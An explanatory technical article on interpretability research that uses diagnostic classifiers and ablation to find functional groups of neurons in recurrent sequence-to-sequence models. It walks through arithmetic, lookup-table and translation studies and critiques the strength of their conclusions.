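# Diagnostic classifiers and hidden-unit ablation for locating functional groups of neurons in sequence-to-sequence models

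## Sequence-to-sequence models, diagnostic classifiers and ablation

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes one sequence as input and produces another, such as the French translation of an English sentence. Its intermediate results are vectors of numbers. Each coordinate of such a vector is a hidden unit, or neuron, and its value at a given moment is its activation. Researchers investigate whether a small set of these units, called a functional group, carries out one identifiable part of the task (a sub-function), such as counting steps or storing a symbol until it has to be output.

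Researchers mostly use two tools to locate functional groups of neurons in sequence-to-sequence models. A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is a separate, usually very simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the network's activations. Ablation overwrites the activations of chosen units with a constant and measures the change in the network's output. The classifier shows what information the units contain, while ablation shows whether the output depends on them.

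### Encoder, decoder and attention

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, built their model from two recurrent neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time, updating a vector called the hidden state from the current symbol and the previous hidden state. The encoder's hidden state after the last input symbol summarizes the whole input. The decoder then generates the output one symbol at a time. Its hidden state at each step depends on its previous hidden state, the summary and the symbol it has just generated. Training adjusts both networks together to make the correct output as probable as possible.

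The weak point of this design is the summary, a vector of fixed length that has to hold an input of any length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, gave the decoder access to the encoder's states at all input positions. Before the decoder writes output symbol $i$, a small extra network compares the decoder's last state $s_{i-1}$ with each encoder state $h_j$ and gives the pair a score $e_{ij}$. The model turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the encoder states:

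$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

This mechanism is called attention. The $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights, and the decoder uses the context vector $c_i$ to choose the next symbol.

One test sentence contained the phrase "European Economic Area", which the model translated as "zone économique européenne", with the noun first, as French requires. When the decoder wrote "zone", the attention weights were concentrated on "Area", skipping "European" and "Economic". The attention then moved back one word at a time, to "Economic" for "économique" and to "European" for "européenne".

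In this example, information about the word "Area" could be in the encoder's state at that position, in the context vector, or in the decoder's state when the decoder produces "zone". A claim that a group of units stores the word therefore has to specify the state and the step.

### The gated recurrent unit

Many of the networks in this literature update their hidden state with the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues introduced in the same paper. They reported that they got no meaningful results from a plain recurrent unit without gates. The equations below follow Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, and leave out the constant bias terms:

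$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh\left(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\right)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input vector at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, and the $W$ and $U$ matrices are learned weights. The operator $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

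The update gate $z_t$ sets how much of each unit's old value is replaced by a candidate value $\tilde{h}$. At $z = 0$ the unit keeps its old value, and at $z = 1$ it takes the candidate value. If a unit holds 0.8, its candidate is −0.4 and its update gate is 0.25, the new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. The reset gate $r_t$ acts earlier, controlling how much the old state contributes to the candidate. When it is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current input.

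Each unit has its own pair of gates, so one unit can hold a value for thirty steps while another changes at every symbol. But the $U$ matrices feed each unit's value into the gates and candidates of all the others at the next step, so overwriting one unit can disturb the whole state a step later.

Cho and colleagues write $z$ and $1 - z$ the other way round, so their open update gate keeps the old value, but the model is the same. Some versions of the GRU apply the reset gate after the multiplication by $U$; Chung and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that both versions worked equally well. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a related architecture that predates the GRU, has three gates and a memory cell separate from its hidden state.

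### Diagnostic classifiers

To build a diagnostic classifier, a researcher freezes the trained network, runs it on many sequences and records the hidden state at every step. Each recorded state gets a label $y_t$, the value that the property of interest ought to have at that point. For a yes-or-no property the linear classifier is

$$P(y_t = 1 \mid h_t) = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

with one weight in $w$ for each hidden unit and a constant $b$. For a property with several possible values there is one such weighted sum per value, and for a numerical property the prediction is simply $w \cdot h_t + b$. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on some of the sequences and measures accuracy on others. A property is decodable if the classifier does clearly better than guessing. (If the answer is "yes" at nine steps out of ten, guessing already scores 90%.)

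The method and its name come from *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017), which extends a 2016 workshop paper. Several other groups independently developed similar techniques at about the same time. Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear classifier because it should read out what is already in the hidden state, while a more powerful classifier might compute the answer from raw traces of the input. They saw this risk in classifying gate values. The network uses these values only after a multiplication and a non-linear step, so a classifier for them would arguably need to be non-linear too, and could then find features that the network never uses.

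### Nested arithmetic in a 15-unit GRU

The test case was a language of spelled-out arithmetic expressions. Its words are the integers from −10 to 10, "plus", "minus" and the two brackets, and the meaning of an expression is its numerical value, so ( ten minus ( five plus three ) ) means 2. Twenty GRUs with 15 hidden units each were trained on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers and tested on expressions with up to nine numbers, or 33 symbols. The GRU is the encoder, and a single linear layer replaces the recurrent decoder, turning the last hidden state into one number. Most of the GRUs handled lengths not seen in training, with errors that grew slowly as the expressions got longer.

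There are at least two ways to do such a sum from left to right. In the recursive strategy, the network works out each bracket separately. When a bracket opens, it puts the result so far and the pending operator on a stack (a last-in, first-out store) and starts again from zero. When the bracket closes, it combines the two results. In the cumulative strategy, the network keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It doesn't need to store earlier results, but it does need to track the mode (whether the next number is added or subtracted) and keep a stack of earlier modes to restore when brackets close.

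Both strategies end with the right answer. They differ in what the hidden state should contain on the way there, as Hupkes (2020), in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, her doctoral dissertation, works out for the expression ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ):

| Symbol just read | Recursive: current result | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode |
|---|---|---|---|
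| ( | 0 | 0 | + |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | + |
| − | 5 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5 | − |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | − |
| − | 2 | 3 | + |
| 3 | −1 | 6 | + |
| ) | −1 | 6 | − |
| + | −1 | 6 | − |
| 7 | 6 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | −1 | + |

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a paper on what it takes to explain an AI system, reduces each column to three sums. The recursive strategy computes 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. The cumulative strategy computes 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. The two strategies predict different numbers at eight of the thirteen steps, which makes the test possible.

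Hupkes and colleagues trained one diagnostic classifier for each column on their best GRU. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions for the cumulative total had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, against 0.52 for the recursive result. Since the two columns coincide at some steps, a network that followed only one of them could still produce a moderate correlation for the other. The classifier for the mode was right 98 to 100% of the time on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% of the time on those with nine. They concluded that the network was unlikely to be using a fully recursive strategy and was instead using one that roughly approximates the cumulative strategy.

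The network matches the cumulative strategy only roughly. The running totals that the classifier read out changed smoothly at every symbol, whereas in the symbolic strategy they jump at each number and stay constant until the next. The classifiers also did badly on right-branching expressions such as ( 3 + ( 4 − ( 5 + 1 ) ) ). These should be easy for the cumulative strategy, because all their brackets close after the last number and the network never has to restore an earlier mode.

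In her dissertation, Hupkes suggested a revised hypothesis that the network might store something only when a minus sign comes before an opening bracket. The network would then have to represent whether the current symbol is within the scope of such a minus, and classifiers could decode this from nearly all her trained GRUs and LSTMs.

She also found that in both the best GRU and the best LSTM, a single unit predicted minus scope almost perfectly by itself, although the classifier put large weights on several units. To test this, she set all but one of the classifier's weights to zero, for each unit in turn. Large weights on several units are therefore poor evidence that the property needs several units. This matters when selecting a functional group by classifier weight, as the lookup-table studies do.

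### Ablation and replacement

Ablation changes the network itself, whereas Hupkes's masking test changed only the classifier. For every unit $i$ in a chosen group, the researcher replaces the activation $h_{t,i}$ with another value $c_i$, continues the computation, and compares the output with the original. Ablation methods differ in how they choose $c_i$.

- Zero ablation sets $c_i = 0$.
- Mean ablation sets $c_i$ to the unit's average activation over a reference set of inputs.
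- Replacement takes $c_i$ from a real activation of the same unit, either at another time step of the same sequence or during a different input. When the researcher draws the other input at random, the usual name is resample ablation.

Zero is often not a neutral replacement value. Suppose a unit stays between 0.7 and 0.9 whatever the input. It carries almost no information, but the rest of the network has adjusted to its presence, and suddenly setting it to zero puts the next step in a state that never occurred in training. The output may then collapse for reasons unrelated to the sub-function. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports this problem in Transformers, which use attention instead of recurrence and whose components all read from and write to one shared vector. The study compared the two ablation methods while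 cutting a model down to the parts that a task needs. Zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

Replacing a unit's activation with its mean keeps the unit in its usual range and removes only its variation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses gradient descent to search for the constant that harms performance least, which makes any remaining damage harder to attribute to a poor choice of constant.

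Replacing a unit's activation with one from another input can test a more specific hypothesis than replacing it with a constant. A constant only removes information, so the researcher would usually predict just that the network gets worse. An activation from another input also introduces different information, which lets the researcher predict a particular wrong answer. For example, if a unit stores a count, giving it the value from two steps earlier should make the network behave as if it were two steps behind. The hypothesis is not confirmed if the network merely breaks down.

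In a recurrent network, the researcher also has to choose when to intervene. After a single overwrite at step $t$, the other units can restore the lost value at step $t + 1$ through the candidate $\tilde{h}$. Overwriting at every step prevents this but disturbs the network more.

Ablation alone is a poor way to discover groups, because there are too many to test. Fifteen units form 32,767 groups, and the 1,000 units in the decoder of Bahdanau and colleagues form 499,500 pairs. Hupkes therefore recommends using ablation to check candidate groups found with another method, such as a diagnostic classifier.

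### Decodable, necessary and sufficient

Three claims about a group of units are easy to confuse. Let $H$ be the set of all hidden units and $S$ the group. Let $A(S)$ be the network's accuracy on the sub-function when the units in $S$ keep their own activations and the researcher ablates all the others.

The property is decodable from $S$ if a classifier given only the units in $S$ can predict it on new sequences. The group is necessary if the sub-function fails without it, meaning $A(H \setminus S)$ is far below $A(H)$. It is sufficient if the sub-function still works with only the group, meaning $A(S)$ is close to $A(H)$. The definition of decodable does not involve the network's output, so even perfect classifier accuracy cannot establish that the group is necessary or sufficient.

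A unit can also be necessary even if nothing can be decoded from it. For example, zero ablation of a unit that always stays near 0.8 may make the network fail, even though the unit's activation carries no information about the input. Mean ablation would probably make the same unit look dispensable, so researchers who claim that a unit is necessary should specify which kind of ablation they used.

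A made-up network with three hidden units shows how the tests come apart. The input contains one bit, 0 or 1 equally often, and the task is to copy it to the output. Unit 1 holds +1 when the bit is 1 and −1 when it is 0. Unit 2 holds exactly the same value. Unit 3 holds +1 or −1 at random. The decoder writes 1 if unit 1 is above zero and writes 0 otherwise, and has no connection to units 2 and 3. Under zero ablation the results are:

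| Group | Probe accuracy from the group | Output accuracy without the group | Output accuracy with only the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Unit 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Unit 3 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Units 1 and 2 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The probe does not distinguish unit 1 from unit 2. Zeroing unit 1 makes the decoder write 0 every time, which is right for half the inputs, while zeroing unit 2 changes nothing. Mean ablation gives the same figures here because the average of equally many +1s and −1s is zero. Replacing unit 1's activation with its activation from an input with the opposite bit has a larger effect, flipping the output every time.

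The weights of a probe trained on all three units do not reveal which unit the decoder uses either. Since units 1 and 2 always agree, only the sum of their weights affects the prediction, so weights of 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2 produce identical answers. The common penalty on squared weights favours the even split, because 2² + 2² = 8 while 4² + 0² = 16. The unit that the decoder uses and the unit that it ignores then get the same weight.

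The last row of the table holds a different trap. Units 1 and 2 together pass all three tests, although unit 2 does nothing. Necessary and sufficient groups can contain passengers, and to find them a researcher has to remove the members one at a time. (That works here because the decoder reads only one of the two copies; where it can use either, redundancy causes errors of its own.)

The arithmetic GRU may contain a real counterpart to unit 2. When Hupkes and colleagues plotted the activations of its fifteen units, the first and twelfth changed sharply whenever the mode switched between plus and minus. The output layer gave the first unit a clear negative weight but hardly used the twelfth. The twelfth could still affect the other units through the recurrent weights. Ablating it would have tested this, but the study did not include ablation.

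## Lookup tables: groups of two units and of thirty-five

In *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019) searched for functional groups in two sets of sequence-to-sequence models that differed only in their training. All the models had a GRU encoder and decoder with attention. One set generalised to new combinations of familiar operations, while the other fitted its training examples and failed on most new ones. Baan and colleagues hypothesised that a compositional solution, one that reuses separate parts, relies on distinct groups of neurons for those parts. If so, only the models that generalised should contain such groups.

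### The task and its test sets

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) designed the lookup table task in *Memorize or generalize?* to isolate the ability to combine known operations. A lookup table maps each of the eight 3-bit strings to a 3-bit string, and no two inputs share an output. The task uses eight of the 8! = 40,320 possible tables, chosen at random and here called t1 to t8. Their entries follow no rule, so a network has to memorize each table, but it can infer from examples that a sequence of table names means applying the tables in order. The eight tables form 64 ordered pairs, including those that use the same table twice.

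Baan and colleagues used a version from Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*. Each bit string and each table name is a single input symbol. The output begins with a copy of the input string and continues with the result after each table. One of their examples is the input 001 t2 t1. Table t2 maps 001 to 000 and t1 maps 000 to 011, so the correct output is 001 000 011:

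| Time step | Input symbol | Operation | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 001 | Copy the string | 001 |
| 1 | t2 | Look up 001 in t2 | 000 |
| 2 | t1 | Look up 000 in t1 | 011 |

The accuracies below are sequence accuracies, so one wrong string makes the whole answer wrong.

At each step the decoder receives its previous output as part of its input. When it has to apply t1 in this example, it has just produced 000, so it needs only the name of the table from the input sequence. A network that works this way can handle any pair of tables once it has learned the eight single ones. Memorizing the answer to 001 t2 t1 as a whole would not help a network with 001 t2 t3.

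Kris Korrel, a co-author of the 2018 paper, gives the exact division of the data in his thesis, *From Sequence to Attention*. There are 576 examples: 64 with a single table and 512 with a pair. All 64 single-table examples are in the training set, so every network sees every entry of every table. The pairs supply four test sets:

- **Held-out inputs.** The training set contains 28 pairs made from t1 to t6, each with six of the eight possible input strings. The other two strings are for testing and validation.
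- **Held-out compositions.** Eight further pairs made from t1 to t6 are absent from training.
- **Held-out tables.** These 24 pairs combine one of t1 to t6 with t7 or t8, which the network has seen only on their own.
- **New compositions.** These are the four pairs made from t7 and t8 alone, with 32 examples in all.

That leaves 232 training examples. The new compositions are the hardest test because neither table appears in a pair during training. In the training examples, t7 and t8 always come right after the bit string, so a network has never processed them as the second table.

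The original study tested networks only on held-out inputs, which is too weak a test. Liška and colleagues trained 50,000 LSTMs, which answered 19.6% of the held-out items correctly on average. About 2% of the networks scored above 80%, seemingly by composition, but even these had probably learned each pair of names as one arbitrary code. When Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 networks on pairs with shuffled names, so that "db", for instance, always stood for the combination of tables a and h, the distribution of scores hardly changed. Such a code is useless for a pair that was never in training.

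### Attentive Guidance

Standard sequence-to-sequence models do badly on all four test sets. Hupkes, Singh and colleagues tried many sizes and several attention mechanisms, and no configuration averaged more than 30% on the held-out data, although all of them were nearly perfect on the training data. Their remedy, Attentive Guidance, adds a second loss (a penalty that training tries to reduce) for attending to the wrong input symbol:

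$$\mathcal{L}_{AG} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,t}\ln \hat{a}_{i,t}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the output, $N$ is the length of the input, and $\hat{a}_{i,t}$ is the attention weight that the decoder gives to input symbol $i$ at output step $t$. The target $a_{i,t}$ is 1 for the symbol that the decoder should attend to and 0 for all others, so the only term left at each step is the negative logarithm of the weight on the correct symbol. If the decoder should attend to t2 but gives weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to 001, t2 and t1, the loss for that step is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If the weight on t2 were 0.99, the loss would be about 0.01.

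Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary loss for wrong outputs. Korrel gave the guidance loss a weight of 1. For lookup tables the target pattern is a diagonal, in which the first output attends to the first input symbol, the second output to the second, and so on. The guidance is present only during training. Afterwards the network computes its own attention weights, and it has the same architecture as the baseline, a model trained without guidance.

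Baan and colleagues trained five guided and five baseline models, each with 512 hidden units in the encoder and 512 in the decoder. Averaged over the five runs, the accuracies were:

| Test set | Guided | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Held-out compositions | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Held-out tables | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| New compositions | 0.87 | 0.02 |

On the new compositions, the guided runs scored from 0.69 to 0.97. Elsewhere the paper compares averages of 0.82 and 0.01, each over three models, which match the first three runs of each kind. The test set has only 32 examples, so one answer changes a run's score by about three percentage points, and small differences mean little.

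When Korrel tested the guided models on three tables instead of two, accuracy dropped sharply because the attention no longer moved along the input correctly. When he supplied the correct attention weights at test time, the models could process much longer sequences. They had learned to apply a table in a reusable way, but not a general rule for moving to the next one.

### Selecting a functional group

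The first property that Baan and colleagues looked for was the current table. For the input 001 t2 t1, a diagnostic classifier should answer t2 from the encoder's state after the second symbol, and t1 from its state after the third. Always giving the most common answer would be right 12.5% of the time. The selection, which adapts a neuron ranking from work on translation models, has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on all 512 encoder units and record its accuracy.
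2. Sort the units by the absolute size of their classifier weights, largest first.
3. Add units to the group one at a time from the top of the list, and measure the accuracy of the prediction from the group after each addition.
4. Stop once the group reaches 95% of the accuracy from step 1.

For a baseline encoder with a full accuracy of 0.98, the target is therefore 0.93. The same procedure can use any other property or set of activations. Baan and colleagues also tried to predict the time step (0, 1 or 2) from the encoder's state, and the current table from the decoder's update and reset gates. These are the averages for each kind of model:

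| Activations | Property | Model | Accuracy, all units | Accuracy, group | Units in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder state | Current table | Guided | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Encoder state | Current table | Baseline | 0.98 | 0.93 | 35 |
| Encoder state | Time step | Guided | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Encoder state | Time step | Baseline | 0.98 | 0.95 | 40 |
| Decoder update gates | Current table | Guided | 1.00 | 0.96 | 22.2 |
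| Decoder update gates | Current table | Baseline | 0.53 | 0.51 | 52 |
| Decoder reset gates | Current table | Guided | 1.00 | 0.96 | 20.8 |
| Decoder reset gates | Current table | Baseline | 0.52 | 0.50 | 44 |

Two units can distinguish eight tables because their activations are continuous. The two activations define a point in a plane, which the classifier divides into eight regions with straight boundaries. It succeeds if the points for each table fall in a different region.

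Liška and colleagues had designed a larger arrangement by hand to find out whether a recurrent network can represent a compositional solution at all. They specified what each of 29 LSTM units should hold and trained the units directly on those values. Eight units held the current table (one unit per table), eight the next table, six the input string, three the position in the output, and four the bits already written. After a separate phase that taught the output layers the single tables, the network answered 96% of all single and paired items correctly. The functional groups in this network are known in advance because its designers assigned them. A group's role can still depend on the time step. The units for the next table have no direct connection to the output, so their content affects it only after the network copies that content into the units for the current table.

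In the guided networks, by contrast, a group is simply the top-ranked units. A unit whose activations vary only slightly needs a large classifier weight to make a difference, so it can rank above a unit with a much clearer signal. The weights also do not indicate how few units would be enough, as the single unit for minus scope in the arithmetic networks showed. The baseline's 35 units are therefore an upper limit, and a better-chosen group might be smaller.

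Baan and colleagues didn't penalize large weights, because they wanted to see how widely each network spreads its information. Omitting the penalty removes the incentive to share weight evenly among duplicate units, but it doesn't make the ranking unique. As a check, they also applied Lundberg and Lee's method of assigning importance to inputs. It seemed to confirm the units they had found, but it selected more units and gave less consistent results.

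The input format gives a simpler explanation for part of the time-step result. Position 0 always contains a bit string and the other two positions always contain table names, so the current symbol is enough to recognise position 0. The classifier only has to distinguish the first table from the second. That distinction could help a guided network move its attention along the input, which is presumably why Baan and colleagues considered counting essential to a compositional solution. They do not report whether the two units that predict the time step are the same two that predict the table. If they are, ablating the pair would disrupt both sub-functions.

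### A memorising encoder that passes

With all units, the classifier reached 0.98 on the baseline's encoder, almost the same as on the guided one. Baan and colleagues had expected it to fail on the baseline. They reasoned that a network that memorises combinations does not treat single tables as parts of the task, so its activations should not reveal which table is present.

Both kinds of network should pass this test, because the label is the symbol that the encoder has just received. In a GRU, the current input enters the gates and the candidate value directly, so it leaves a trace in the new state unless the network's weights suppress it. A memorising network can't suppress it, because t2 and t3 must affect its state differently for it to store different answers for 001 t2 t1 and 001 t3 t1. A more demanding test would have required decoding something that the encoder was not receiving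 at that moment, such as the first table after it had read the second.

The groups differ in size, at 2 units against 35, which is good evidence that the guided encoders concentrate information about the current symbol in fewer units. It is weaker evidence that compositional solutions need this concentration, because the two kinds of model differ in training as well as behaviour. Guidance pushes the decoder to read from one encoder state at a time, which favours encoders whose state at a table's position makes that table easy to identify. The small groups could therefore be a by-product of training the attention.

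A later model, seq2attn, generalises without any such training signal. In *Transcoding compositionally*, Korrel, Dankers and colleagues (2019) placed an extra recurrent module between the encoder and the decoder. At each step the module selects one input symbol and passes the decoder only that symbol's embedding, the vector that represents the symbol before the encoder processes it. Seq2attn scored 100% on held-out inputs, compositions and tables, while the baseline scored 38%, 43% and 8% respectively.

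In seq2attn, the encoder's states affect only the choice of symbol. The decoder gets the table's identity from the embedding, so the network can be fully compositional without a group of encoder units that passes on this information. A diagnostic classifier could probably still detect the table's identity in the encoder's states, for the same reason as in the baseline.

### The decoder's gates

Accuracy on the decoder's gates did differ between the two kinds of model. The classifiers predicted the current table perfectly from the guided decoder's gates, but only about half the time from the baseline's.

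Baan and colleagues concluded that the guided decoder uses information about the current table to process the tables one by one, while the baseline's gates show no activation patterns specific to particular tables. The second conclusion is too strong, because the baseline's accuracy of 53% is more than four times the 12.5% expected from guessing. A linear classifier may also be too simple to detect all the information in the gates, a concern raised in the original work on diagnostic classifiers.

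The groups for the baseline's gates, with 52 and 44 units, are also hard to compare with the guided ones. The selection stops at 95% of each model's own full accuracy, so for the baseline it stops at an accuracy of about 0.5. The 52 and 44 units are the number needed for a poor prediction, not a more spread-out encoding of the table.

The guided gates' perfect score is largely due to the attention. In the attention mechanism of Bahdanau and colleagues, the context vector is part of the decoder's input, and the gates are computed from that input. A guided decoder that has to apply t2 attends almost entirely to the encoder's state at t2, so its gates receive a nearly clean signal for t2. The baseline's attention is spread over several symbols, so its gates receive a mixture. The classifier result shows that information about the table reaches the gates at the right step, but not that the gates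 with the largest classifier weights apply the table.

Baan and colleagues also counted how often each gate was nearly closed (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). In the baselines, most update gates were usually nearly closed, so the units mostly kept their old values. In the guided decoders, some update gates were often nearly open and took in new information. Baan and colleagues offer one interpretation, that these gates selectively admit the input that matters at the current step. This would fit a network that takes a new table at each step, but the counts can't show which table a gate responds to.

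A network can have informative encoder states and still generalise poorly. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that a network that fails on new combinations may lack representations that would support them, or may have such representations in one module while a later module fails to use them. Test accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these causes. The baseline's classifier results seem to favour the second, with an adequate encoder and a decoder at fault. If so, a guided model should be able to work with a baseline encoder, and Baan and colleagues tested this.

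### Swapping components

They took a component from a trained baseline, put it into a trained guided model and froze its weights. They then retrained the rest of the model with guidance for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training set). The components were the whole encoder, the whole decoder, and three parts of each: the embeddings, the input weights (the $W$ matrices in the GRU equations) and the recurrent weights (the $U$ matrices). These are the accuracies on the new compositions, averaged over three models, with standard deviations:

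| Frozen baseline component | From the encoder | From the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Embeddings | 0.75 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.07 |
| Input weights | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.08 |
| Recurrent weights | 0.79 ± 0.12 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |

The guided model without a swap scored 0.82 ± 0.12.

With the baseline's encoder, accuracy fell to 0.17, even though the decoder had up to 100 epochs to adapt to it. The baseline's encoder was therefore inadequate, although a linear classifier could read the current table from its states almost without error. One possible reason is that the encoder's state for a table depends too much on what came before. The decoder learns to use t7 only from examples in which t7 follows the bit string. In the new compositions it must also use t7 as the second table, where a baseline encoder may represent it differently.

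Accuracy fell to 0.31 with the baseline's decoder embeddings and to 0.60 with its decoder input weights, but its decoder recurrent weights did not lower accuracy. The embeddings turn the decoder's previous output into numbers, and the input weights feed those numbers into the state. In a compositional solution, the intermediate result takes this route. After writing 000, the decoder needs 000 as input to look it up in t1.

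A heat map of the decoder's embedding weights is consistent with this. Rows 2 to 10 have large weights in the guided model, but in the baseline only row 2, the row for the start-of-sequence symbol, does. The other eight rows probably correspond to the eight bit strings. If so, the guided decoder relies heavily on the string it has just produced, while the baseline decoder makes little use of it.

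Baan and colleagues noticed that two swaps improved the score, to 0.89 and 0.91, and suggested that guidance may give these components suboptimal weights. The evidence for this is weak, because the comparison value of 0.82 comes from three models with a standard deviation of 0.12, and all five guided models average 0.87.

They also made the reverse swaps, freezing guided components inside baseline models and retraining without guidance. None of these models improved significantly, and accuracy was 0.02 with either the whole guided encoder or the whole guided decoder. The frozen guided encoder still contains the two units that predict the current table, but the network trained around it could not handle new compositions. The presence of those two units is therefore not enough to make a network compositional.

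Successful swaps are harder to interpret than failures. Model stitching, a related technique, joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another and trains only a small connecting layer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires this layer to be flexible enough to translate between the two networks without adding capacity. Baan and colleagues retrained everything outside the frozen component, which allows much more adaptation. Even with the stricter stitching method, joined networks can perform well when their parts do not correspond. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites work in which distant layers of classifiers could often be joined with high accuracy. So the score of 0.79 with the baseline's recurrent encoder weights does not show that the guided encoder's own recurrent weights were unimportant,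 because the rest of the network may have adapted to the replacement.

### Pruning to the strongest units

Baan and colleagues also plotted the strongest 1% of the networks' weights. The plots showed a few units with many strong connections in the guided models and a more cluttered picture in the baselines. On average, 93% of the units in the guided models' functional groups were among the 5% of units with the strongest weights. Baan and colleagues inferred that these units very likely played an essential role. However, a unit's influence on others depends on how its activation varies as well as on the strength of its connections.

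Their final experiment removed all but the 5% of units with the largest weights from the encoder and the decoder of each guided model. That leaves about 26 of the 512 units in each. Accuracy on the new compositions fell to 12.4%. After 20 epochs of retraining it rose to 92.5%, above the 82.3% that they report for the full networks. (They averaged the pruned accuracy over all models. If the retrained figure is also an average over all five, the fairer comparison is with 87%, and the improvement is about half as large.)

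Before retraining, this is close to a test of sufficiency, and the most strongly connected units failed it. But removing 95% of the network's units amounts to zero-ablating them all at once, so some of the damage may have come from the unfamiliar zeros. Mean ablation would have disrupted the network less.

The measure also does not show where the failure occurred. A network that copied the string, applied the first table correctly and then guessed among the eight possible final strings would score 12.5%. Accuracy at each output step would have shown whether the pruned networks failed only at the second table or earlier.

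Because the network was retrained, the experiment shows only that about 26 units in each half are enough to learn most of the task from the weights left by pruning, not that these units already carried out the task in the original network. They could have learned missing functions during the twenty epochs of retraining, which is a fifth of the maximum for the original training. The drop to 12.4% suggests that the original network was using the removed units, though Baan and colleagues argue that those units could not have been crucial because others were able to take over their functions.

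The pruning also did not test the groups that the classifier selected. It kept units based on the size of their weights in the network, so it retained many units outside those groups and could have removed a few of their members. The paper does not report ablating only a classifier-selected group or keeping only such a group, so it is unknown whether the guided encoder's two units for the current table are necessary or sufficient.

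A replacement experiment could test their role. While the encoder processes 001 t2 t1, a researcher could overwrite the two units at t1 with their activations from an input that has t3 in the same place. If the decoder relies on these units to select the table, the output should change from 001 000 011 to 001 000 followed by the entry for 000 in t3. If the output stays the same, the decoder must also be using other units. Any other output would suggest that the replacement disrupted the model more generally.

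Baan and colleagues' pruned networks averaged 92.5% on a test of 32 examples, which leaves two or three wrong answers per network. This does not support the claim in their conclusion that 26 neurons are enough for "a perfect solution". They report the pruned networks' accuracy only for this test set.

They are still puzzling, though, because small networks trained from scratch had done worse. Hupkes, Singh and colleagues had found that guided models need a certain number of hidden units to generalise well, and the smallest they tried had 32. The pruned networks managed with about 26, so they probably kept something useful from their original training. One could test whether it lay specifically in the most strongly connected units by keeping 26 randomly chosen units instead and retraining them for the same 20 epochs.

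## Ranking neurons in translation models

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) devised the neuron ranking that Baan and colleagues later adapted to lookup tables. They studied recurrent sequence-to-sequence models with attention that translate between English and French and from German to English. Each model's two-layer LSTM encoder had 2,000 units in all. For comparison, the team also trained LSTM language models, which predict the next word of a text.

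Unlike a lookup-table task, a translation model has no list of sub-functions written by its designers, so researchers have to guess what its parts might be. Dalvi and colleagues started from grammar. A decoder that has to choose a French verb form presumably needs information about the tense of the English verb, and some encoder units may supply it.

### A classifier with two penalties

To rank the units for a property such as part of speech, Dalvi and colleagues ran the encoder on 20,000 sentences and recorded its state $z_i$ at each word. An automatic tagger supplied the label $l_i$ (noun, verb and so on). They then trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from the states by minimizing

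$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\theta$ contains one weight for each combination of unit and label. The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the third, the L2 penalty, is the sum of their squares. Using both penalties together is called elastic net regularization.

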